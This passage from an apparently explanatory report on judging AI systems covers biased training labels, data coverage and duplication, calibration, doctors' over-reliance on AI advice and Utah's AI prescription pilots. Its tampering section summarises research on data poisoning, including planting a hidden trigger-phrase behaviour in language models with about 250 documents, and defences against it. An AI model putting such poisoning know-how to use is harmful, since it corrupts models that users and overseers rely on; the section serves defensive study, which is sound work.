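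The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, without using race as an input. The hospital treated that prediction as a measure of need. Sicker people generally cost more to treat, but at the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than care for White patients. Likely reasons, according to the study, include difficulty in getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

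Obermeyer and colleagues found little racial bias when they compared the software's risk scores with patients' later costs, the label it was trained to predict. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But the researchers found a large bias when they compared the scores with health. At the score needed for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

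They also trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the label.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

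Each model was the best at predicting its own target, and all three did reasonably well on the others. Based on accuracy alone, the hospital would have had little reason to prefer one model, but the share of Black patients selected nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then developed a label that combined health with cost, leaving the inputs and the training method unchanged. The new label reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

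To run this check, a reviewer writes down what the label records and what the decision is about, then considers who would have a high value of one and a low value of the other. In COMPAS the label was arrest, while the decision was about crime; the screening tool uses a diagnosis as the label for a decision about disease. The reviewer should then measure what matters directly in some patients, as the researchers did with blood pressure and blood tests. If two groups have equal scores but differ on that measure, the label is a poor substitute.

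### Coverage, age and duplication

Coverage is how fully the training data includes the people and situations the system will be used for. A developer can list the conditions of use, such as scanner, clinic, age group and severity of illness, and count the training examples for each combination. Errors that cluster in combinations with few examples are a sign of poor coverage.

Counting works only for situations that somebody recorded. A product owner in the car industry told Gopinath and colleagues about crash data collected by equipment inside the vehicle. The worst crashes destroy the equipment, so a team can have data on 10,000 crashes and still lack the most severe tenth, which the product owner said makes up 95% of fatal accidents. The team would need another source, such as police reports, to notice the gap. A hospital has the same problem with patients who died or went elsewhere before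 anyone scanned them.

ISO lists representativeness and balance as separate characteristics, and a data set often can't have both. If 10% of a hospital's patients are ill, a representative sample will be about 10% ill. A developer may prefer a balanced set, half ill and half healthy, so that the model has enough cases of illness to learn from. But a model trained on that set will overestimate everyone's risk. When it estimates a patient's risk at 50%, the true risk at this hospital is 10%, because the odds of illness are one to nine there, compared with one to one in the balanced set. The developer can correct for this, but only if someone has recorded how the balanced set was made.

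The age of training data matters when the world or the equipment has changed since the data was collected. The hospital can train a model on older records, test it on the newest year's and see how far accuracy falls. After installation, stale data can cause a gradual rise in errors or lead a chatbot to present old information as current. Aging equipment can also introduce errors into the data. Gopinath and colleagues' review describes Kabashkin's simulation of software that monitors aircraft hydraulics, which was repeatedly trained on data that included bad readings from slowly drifting sensors. The share of faults that the software detected fell from 91.1% to 78.3%. Removing the effect of the bad readings from the model reversed much of this decline.

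A program can easily find exact duplicates by computing a short code from each file and looking for matching codes. Finding near-copies, such as two scans of one patient on the same day, requires comparing their content. Repeated examples count more than once in training, and a language model may reproduce word for word a passage that appears many times in its training data.

Copies do the most damage when they appear in both the training data and the test set. Suppose a tool is 92% accurate on new patients, but a fifth of the test scans belong to patients whose scans were also in the training data, and it gets all of those right. Its measured accuracy will be 93.6%. Keeping all of a patient's scans in the same set prevents this. Some repetition is legitimate, however, since reweighting deliberately counts some cases several times.

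### Tampering

In an attack known as data poisoning, someone adds material to the training data to change what a model learns. Language models are vulnerable to it because developers collect much of the training text from public websites.

A very small amount of false training data can make a language model give harmful answers more often. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues (2025) in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful answers became 4.8% more frequent, but scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a hospital that compared models by those scores would have had no warning. Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. It caught about 92% of the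 harmful answers, and about 81% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

A large amount of clean training data may offer little protection against poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and tried to plant a hidden behaviour that would appear only when a prompt contained a particular phrase. They succeeded at every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Attempts with 100 documents failed.

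Developers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. If the number of poisoned documents matters instead, training text that is 99.999% clean could still contain enough of them for an attack to work. The main experiment only made models produce gibberish, and today's leading models are probably much larger than the ones tested. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the hidden behaviour, by an amount that depended on how the poisoned text had been mixed in.

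Ordinary tests are unlikely to find a behaviour triggered by a phrase that testers don't think to type. According to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, it is impractical and too expensive for experts to screen all of a language model's training data. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defences by when they apply. Before training, software can look for suspicious examples and remove them. During training, it can favour examples that seem reliable or limit the influence of the rest. After training, it can use a small set of clean examples to check the model for signs of poisoning. The defences used during and after training require access to the model's inner workings, which customers of an online service do not have.

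*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's classification of such attacks and the defences against them. A new NIST draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), focuses on AI agents and is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

### Machine-made data

A growing share of the text online comes from language models, and developers also produce training data with models on purpose. Where the origin of a text is recorded, its share is easy to count. Otherwise a developer must estimate it with a detector, which makes mistakes. Write *s* for the true share of machine-made text, and MR and FAR for the detector's miss rate and false alarm rate. The detector flags a share

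*f* = *s* × (1 − MR) + (1 − *s*) × FAR,

so the true share is

*s* = (*f* − FAR) / (1 − MR − FAR).

A detector with the screening tool's error rates would miss 16% of machine-made texts and wrongly flag 5% of the others. In a collection in which 10% of the texts were machine-made, it would flag 12.9%. The formula recovers the true 10% from that figure if the error rates still hold. They may not, because newer models write differently from the ones used to test the detector.

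The main worry is model collapse, in which models get worse when trained repeatedly on model-generated data. Gopinath and colleagues cite research by Shumailov and colleagues (2024) that found this effect. One interviewee called machine-made text "silver data" at best and feared "an infinite loop of models training on their own data".

Suppose a model learns from 100 sentences, one of which contains a rare expression, and then writes 100 new sentences, each with a 1% chance of containing it. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, a second model that learns only from the new sentences will never use the expression, and neither will any later model trained the same way. Rare expressions are more likely to disappear than common ones, so a sign of failure is that outputs become more alike and unusual cases go missing. If every model also learns from the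 original 100 sentences, the expression can't disappear. The example therefore supports keeping the original data, but not avoiding machine-made data altogether.

Some machine-made data is better than real data. One of the practitioners trusted artificial scenes more than outdoor measurements for teaching a system to judge distance, because the program that draws a scene has the exact distance to every object. Another used artificial scenarios to cover rare events. Both kinds of data contain information that the model being trained did not have. By contrast, a third practitioner described examples generated from a handful of real ones, which all clustered around the originals and taught the system little about the boundaries between categories. These are individual accounts, not measurements, but they suggest that the share of machine-made data matters less than how it was made and whether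 it was independently checked.

### Whether accurate outputs need sound data

Models can learn well from labels that contain many mistakes, as long as the mistakes are random. Suppose a patient with a certain kind of scan has a probability *p* of being ill, and the records give the wrong answer for a random share *e* of all patients. The probability that the records call such a patient ill is

*p* × (1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*) × *e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × *p*.

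The recorded risk rises with the true risk *p* as long as the error rate *e* is below one half. With 20% of labels wrong, true risks of 10%, 50% and 90% are recorded as 26%, 50% and 74%. A model with enough examples will still rank the patients correctly, but the differences between them have shrunk to 60% of their true size. To tell two kinds of patient apart as well as it would with correct labels, the model needs at least 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many examples.

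The shortcut for finding wrong road labels depends on the same effect, because a model can spot mistakes in its own training data only if it has learned the right pattern despite them. An interviewee on that project said most machine-made labels for a large general model only have to be good enough.

Even random errors distort the probabilities, though. With 20% of labels wrong, no patient's apparent risk is below 20%, so a hospital that flagged everyone above 10% would flag every patient. To flag the right patients, it would have to know the error rate and raise the threshold to 26%.

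Systematic errors are worse, and more data does not correct them. If doctors miss 40% of the illness in group B, the records will show only 60% of the true risk there. A patient in group B with a 15% risk will get a score of 9% and not be flagged, while a patient in group A with the same risk will be. If the doctors never recognise a sign of the disease, a model trained on their labels will learn that the sign is harmless.

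For language models, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how overall quality falls as the share of corrupted text grows. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether some of the text was corrupted, and tested both on clean text. The measure was perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Writing ε for the corrupted share, they found that perplexity rose by a proportion of roughly

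Δ = *C* × ε^*a*,

where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

The exponent *a* determines how much damage a small amount of corruption does. If *a* is 2, cutting the corrupted share to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth, so small amounts are nearly harmless. If *a* is one half, the same cut leaves about a third of the damage. Halder and colleagues prove that under smooth conditions *a* should normally be 2, because a well-trained model is near a minimum of the error, where small changes to the model raise the error only slightly. Their experiments gave exponents that were not whole numbers. They explain this with a simplified model in which rare examples carry much of the information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples during training loses some of that information, but not limiting it lets in more of the corruption.

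At a comparable stage of training, both *C* and *a* rose with model size. These results measure average quality under random corruption, and an average can hide a specific planted falsehood, as the medical experiment showed.

Sound training data is therefore neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for accurate outputs. A model can rank patients correctly from records with many random mistakes, and developers can sometimes correct known errors afterwards. But language models can produce falsehoods even after learning from error-free text, and a perfect set of records from one hospital may not suit another. A model can't recover information that is systematically missing from its data, such as a whole kind of illness, unless something else supplies it.

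The requirements for test data are stricter. A model may perform well despite random errors in its training labels, but measuring how well it performs requires some answers that are known to be right. If the hospital can afford to verify only 1,000 diagnoses, it should usually verify those in the test set.

### When the developer withholds the data

Buyers can rarely inspect training data, but they can ask for documentation. A datasheet, a format proposed by Gebru and colleagues, describes what a data set contains, how it was collected and what it is meant for. A model card does the same for a finished model and usually includes test results. Some developers also publish a summary of their training sources. A buyer can use these documents to judge the data's age, origin and coverage, and sometimes to see what the labels stand for. If a datasheet for the American care software had listed "total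 medical expenditure" as the label, a careful reader would have spotted the problem.

Documents are less useful for finding wrong labels or tampering, because developers can only describe faults they know about. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) examined ten model cards. All ten explained the quality of the data or the tests in some way, but none described how the developer would keep checking accuracy afterwards. Ordinary cards may well be worse, since five of the ten came from a group that earlier studies had praised.

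Testing the model's behaviour can fill some of the gaps. Asking a language model about events from successive months shows roughly where its knowledge ends. If it can continue an obscure document word for word, the document was probably in its training data, which is how OpenAI found that several models had seen the SWE-bench tasks. The best test of the screening tool uses patients from the hospital's own clinics, includes enough ill people from each group, and checks the tool's results against a better method. This would reveal the tool's 40% miss rate in group B even if the supplier disclosed nothing about its data. It would not show whether the cause was wrong labels, poor coverage or an old scanner, so the hospital would still need the supplier's help to fix the problem.

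Behavioural tests are weakest against deliberate tampering. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, any of which might trigger a hidden behaviour. A buyer worried about tampering should ask who could add to or alter the training data and what screening the developer did. For important uses, the buyer can also ask the developer to let an independent auditor inspect the data and the model in confidence.

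## Finding out whether users rely on the right outputs

A system that is right 90% of the time is hard to use well if nobody can tell which answers are wrong. Suppose a journalist asks a chatbot for 100 facts and ten of the answers are false. If all 100 look equally convincing, she has to check every one to avoid publishing an error, which saves her little work. Checking 20 at random would find only two errors on average. She could find many more if the chatbot expressed doubt about the answers most likely to be false and she checked those first. Either the chatbot or the user can fail here, so a tester has to examine both the system's stated confidence and how users respond to it.

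### Calibration

A well-calibrated system is correct on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. If a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A user who tolerates a 10% risk of error would then accept all 100 answers, 30 of which are wrong.

The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

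ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *n*) × |conf_b − acc_b|.

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in bin *b*, *n* is the total number of answers, and conf_b and acc_b are the bin's average confidence and accuracy. If the 100 answers above were the whole test, the ECE would be 0.20. Adding 100 answers given at 60% confidence, 60 of them right, would halve the ECE to 0.10, because the second bin's confidence matches its accuracy.

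The measured error depends on where the tester draws the bins. Suppose one bin contains 50 answers given at 82% confidence, of which 49 are right, and 50 given at 98% confidence, of which 41 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the bin shows no error, although the system is less accurate when it is more confident.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Good calibration alone does not show users which answers are wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model has an ECE of zero if it gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. The journalist's chatbot could attach "90% sure" to all 100 answers and be perfectly calibrated, but she would still not know which ten to distrust. She also needs the chatbot to give higher confidence to its right answers than to its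 wrong ones. Statisticians call this discrimination, which here has nothing to do with treating people unfairly.

Suppose a second chatbot also answers 90 of the 100 questions correctly. It states 97.5% confidence for 80 answers, of which 78 are right, and 60% for the other 20, of which 12 are right. It is perfectly calibrated too, but the journalist can find eight of the ten mistakes by checking only the 20 low-confidence answers.

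The Brier score distinguishes these chatbots. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The first chatbot scores 0.09 and the second 0.0675. Another measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for the first chatbot, no better than random guessing, and 0.83 for the second.

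*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results for language models answering factual questions. It found that AUROC, which here measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. Confidence scores of that quality are useful, but the paper estimates that cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also discard more than half of its right ones. If 75 of 100 answers were right, the user would be left with about 37 right answers and two wrong ones.

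### How well language models state their confidence

Most chatbots don't display a probability, but a user can ask for one. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private. Some needed careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability that its answer was right.

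Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was one of the newest. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so the human result is more impressive than it looks. A model that always states its overall accuracy *a* as its confidence scores *a*(1 − *a*). Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 this way, and it improved on that by 28% by varying its confidence. The volunteer was right only 70.5% of the time, so they would have scored 0.208 with constant confidence, and they improved on that by half. However, one volunteer is a very small sample, and people may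 find it unusually easy to recognise that they can't know the colour of a kiosk. Developers have released newer models since.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models' overconfidence varied by task. In the worst setting it tested, their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. A hospital therefore can't treat a model's good calibration on general knowledge as evidence that its stated confidence is reliable on drug doses.

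Part of the problem is that a model can contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the numbers inside models as they produced answers. One pattern in those numbers was a well-calibrated guide to whether the answer was right, but a nearly unrelated pattern determined the model's stated confidence. Adjusting the model's internal activity so that its stated confidence followed the first pattern substantially reduced the calibration error. This result is encouraging, but the method requires access to the model's inner workings.

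*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that the usual measures of confidence miss much of what goes wrong with AI agents, because an agent doesn't just give a final answer. It must repeatedly decide whether to act, gather more evidence, check a result or ask for help. Small doubts also add up over a long task. A well-calibrated agent that is 95% sure of each of ten independent steps has only about a 60% chance of getting all ten right. A user who sees "95% confident" beside every step could easily think the whole task is safe to leave unchecked.

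### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that users accept. The under-reliance rate is the share of correct outputs that users reject.

Suppose a system errs in 20 of 100 cases. The user corrects 8 of those errors but changes 4 of the 80 right answers to wrong ones. The over-reliance rate is 12/20, or 60%, and the under-reliance rate is 4/80, or 5%. That leaves 16 errors, 12 old and 4 new, so the user has raised accuracy from 80% to 84%. Another user might correct 14 errors and wrongly change 10 right answers, which also leaves 16. Final accuracy is the same for both users, so it doesn't show that the first should question the system more often and the second should mostly overrule it less.

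Write *e* for the system's error rate, *O* for the over-reliance rate and *U* for the under-reliance rate. The error rate of the user and system together is

*e* × *O* + (1 − *e*) × *U*.

Whether a user's habits reduce errors therefore depends on how often the system is wrong. The hospital's screening tool made 610 errors in 10,000 patients. A doctor with the first user's two rates would leave 366 of them uncorrected and wrongly change about 470 of the 9,390 right outputs, raising the total to 836 errors. With those rates, a user reduces errors only if the system is wrong in more than about 11% of cases. The doctor might still do more good than harm if most of the errors she corrected were missed illnesses, since the hospital counts a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

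To measure both rates, the hospital needs cases with known answers, including enough where the tool's output was wrong, and a record of what doctors decided before and after seeing the output. Accuracy figures for the tool alone don't include this information.

### What people think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares users' confidence in a model with the model's confidence in its own answers. It measures the model's confidence by the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. Users never see these probabilities. For example, a model might give option C a probability of 46%, choose it because the other options scored lower, and then write a fluent explanation of why C is right.

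The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science, and a version of GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions. The researchers chose the questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, which made them harder than average. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its questions, PaLM 2 on 50% and GPT-4o on 63%.

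With the models' ordinary explanations, participants overestimated how often the answers were right. Their judgments also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal probabilities did. In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations of three lengths, worded to express low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that a doubtful answer began with an expression of doubt, participants' estimates were better calibrated and they were better at spotting errors.

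These models are old, and most participants knew little about the subjects of the multiple-choice questions, so they had to judge largely by how the explanation sounded. A specialist would be better able to judge the content. But people often ask chatbots about things they don't know, and the result suggests that a developer can reduce over-reliance by changing a few words at the start of an answer, provided the model's internal confidence is reliable.

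### Doctors and wrong advice

Expertise does not prevent over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. All 44 had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

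Assessors who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Doctors given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the sound-recommendation group and 76.1% in the flawed-recommendation group. These averages include the three cases in which everyone had sound advice. If the planted errors did not affect scores in those cases, the difference in the other three was about twice as large, roughly 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

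The trial had no group of doctors working without AI, so it doesn't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made the professionals less accurate than they were without any.

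The effect on radiologists was even larger in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

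The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The studies therefore measure how people respond to an error, not how much harm a good system causes. Over-reliance could be worse with a system that rarely fails, because its users have less reason to look for mistakes.

Doctors can also rely too little on a model's good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Under-reliance is the most likely explanation, since the doctors had good advice available and gained almost nothing from it. They may also have asked the model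 narrower questions than the researchers did.

### Explanations, warnings and cited sources

Explanations could in principle solve the problem by letting a doctor check the reasoning behind a suggested diagnosis. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* makes this case but notes that studies had largely neglected how explanations influence doctors' decisions. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. This fits the finding by Steyvers and colleagues about length, since a model can write a persuasive explanation for a false answer as easily as for a true one. *Cognitive reshaping* also reports that users defer more when an output is harder to check, so an explanation should help most when it points to something the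 user can quickly verify, such as a spot on a scan.

Specific warnings look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial much like the one in Pakistan the year before, with 72 AI-trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. This time every doctor received recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. Half also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. Each rating was an average of ratings from three other language models. Doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

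The trial tested the two warnings together, so it doesn't show which one helped. But the lights vary from case to case, and only a signal that varies can help a doctor decide which recommendation to doubt. A notice saying "AI can make mistakes" at the foot of every page applies equally to every answer. The lights may have worked unusually well in this trial because the researchers inserted the errors on purpose, and other models could probably spot them. If a model makes a mistake because medical texts generally lack some information, the other three models are likely to make the same mistake, and the light would be green.

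Cited sources help only users who open them and check that they support the claim. The EBU's study of news answers found that some cited sources did not. A link that nobody opens may do harm by making a false statement look verified. A tester can measure whether users check sources by inserting false claims into a set of answers, giving each a real but irrelevant link, and counting how many users notice.

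### What surveys show

Surveys reach many more people than experiments do, but they record what people say about their behaviour. One of the largest, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems. Yet among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

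People evidently rely on AI without trusting it, as Baier's shoppers did with their local shop. But it would be a mistake to subtract one figure from the other, because the first describes the public and the second describes employees who use AI. Someone who doesn't check a meeting summary is not necessarily relying on it too much, because the summary may be right, or an error in it may not matter.

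A survey can't measure over-reliance or under-reliance, because respondents can't say how many errors they missed. The 56% who reported mistakes includes only people who noticed their mistakes. Employees may also be reluctant to admit that they don't check, or may remember checking more than they did. Interviews have the same limits, though they can show where checking fails. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the United Kingdom, ten of whom described having to take other companies' compliance on "blind faith".

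### Staged reliance in Utah

An organisation that doesn't yet know how far to rely on a system can check every output at first and fewer as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with prescriptions in a one-year pilot. Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has prescribed acne treatments to adults there without a visit to a doctor. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can select only from treatments approved in advance and does not offer oral medicines or cover severe acne.

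Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400 patients, the system prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews each decision afterwards. After that, doctors check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the sample as weekly, whereas ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company as promising to review 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system refers to a doctor. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

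The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) specifies that the state's permission is not an endorsement of the system. It also forbids the company to use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the system's outputs, which gives the company a reason to keep checking after the formal reviews become less frequent.

An earlier Utah pilot shows how agreement figures can mislead. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a similar schedule, in which doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals that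 the AI recommended in the first five months. The figure rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either the first doctor or a second one approved it. But the second doctor reviewed only renewals that the first had not approved, which could only raise the figure, whereas reviewing the approved ones as well might have lowered it.

### What error rate the reviews could detect

If a share *r* of prescriptions contain a serious error, and doctors recognise every error they review, the chance that they find none in *n* prescriptions is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The table gives the chance that they find at least one, counting one prescription per patient.

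| True rate of serious errors | First 100 patients | First 500 patients | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 87% | over 99% | about 150 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | about 30,000 |

A clean record over *n* cases is therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 3% for 100 patients and 0.6% for 500. The pilot's early stages can show that the system doesn't often make serious mistakes, but they will probably miss a dangerous error that affects one patient in 1,000. That may be acceptable for creams that treat mild acne, but not for a drug that can kill.

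Checking 100 cases is also an imprecise test of the 95% agreement target. If doctors would agree with a system 92% of the time in the long run, it has about an 18% chance of reaching 95 agreements in its first 100 cases. A system with a long-run rate of exactly 95% has a 38% chance of falling short.

The later samples are less likely to reveal problems. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, ten of them are wrong, and a doctor reviews 100 at random. The sample has about a 35% chance of containing none of the ten. If an update tripled the errors to 30, the sample would still have nearly a one-in-five chance of containing no more than one. Reviewing every reported side effect will catch some of the errors the sample misses, but patients may not report a treatment that does nothing.

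All these figures depend on the reviewing doctors noticing the mistakes, and the trials in Pakistan give reason to doubt that they would. If the doctors had an over-reliance rate of 60%, like the user in the earlier example, and never rejected a correct prescription, a system that is wrong in 10% of cases would appear wrong in only 4%, and its 96% agreement would pass the test. Nolla Health has reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the system is very good or the reviewers are lenient. Having two doctors review each of the first 100 prescriptions helps, unless the same plausible suggestion sways both.

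Utah could measure this directly. Some doctors could choose a treatment from the questionnaire and the scans before seeing the system's choice, and the company could add a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the after-the-fact reviews and count how many the doctors catch. If the system produces a useful confidence signal, doctors should review the prescriptions with the lowest confidence as well as a random sample. In the journalist's example, checking the fifth of answers with the lowest confidence found four times as many errors as checking a random fifth. Doctors would still need the random sample to estimate the overall error rate and to find mistakes the system made with high confidence.

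## Assessing safety as a separate question

The screening tool misses 160 of 1,000 ill patients, and their outcome depends on what the hospital does with people the tool doesn't flag. If the hospital uses the tool only to decide who sees a specialist first, it will examine everyone eventually, and the 160 will get treatment late. If it sends unflagged patients home, nobody will look for their illness again until they feel worse.

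Suppose the delay seriously harms 1 in 100 of the ill patients who wait, while going untreated seriously harms 1 in 4.

| Per 10,000 patients | Everyone sees a specialist eventually | Unflagged patients go home |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| Miss rate | 16% | 16% |
| Missed patients | 160, treated late | 160, untreated |
| Expected number seriously harmed | 1.6 | 40 |

The tool's test results are identical in both cases, but sending unflagged patients home does 25 times as much harm. Half of the 40 people seriously harmed would come from group B, which makes up a fifth of the patients. The difference comes from the appointment rules, which a supplier never sees when testing the tool on stored scans. In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, the MIT safety engineer calls safety a "system property". Here the system includes the software, the specialists, the waiting list and the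 booking office.

### What counts as safe

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises standards writers on safety, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where risk combines the probability and severity of harm. NIST's definition, taken from ISO/IEC TS 5723, requires that a system not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions".

The TS 5723 wording has no threshold. Taken literally, it would make every diagnostic tool unsafe, because every such tool will eventually miss somebody who is seriously ill. Guide 51 lets the hospital compare risks. The hospital might tolerate 1.6 serious harms per 10,000 patients if its doctors did worse without the tool, but not 40. However, the people who decide what is tolerable are often not the patients who bear the risk.

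The phrase "under defined conditions" is useful because safety depends on conditions, but a supplier can exploit it. For example, a supplier could declare its tool safe provided that a doctor also examines every patient the tool doesn't flag, and then sell the tool to hospitals that want to avoid those examinations. A buyer should compare the supplier's conditions with its own plans for using the tool.

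Guide 51 covers much the same harms as TS 5723, and neither lists a refused loan or a lost job. Leveson defines safety more broadly in *Engineering a Safer World*, as the absence of accidents. An accident is an unplanned and unacceptable loss, which can be a loss of money, information or a mission.

### Reliable but unsafe

Leveson argues that a system can be unsafe even if none of its parts fail, although engineers often assume otherwise. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. As the craft descended, its legs unfolded and their sensors produced brief spurious signals. This noise was expected, so the legs had not failed. The software's developers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines, as specified, and the craft crashed. Its designers had not considered how the legs and the engine software might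 affect each other.

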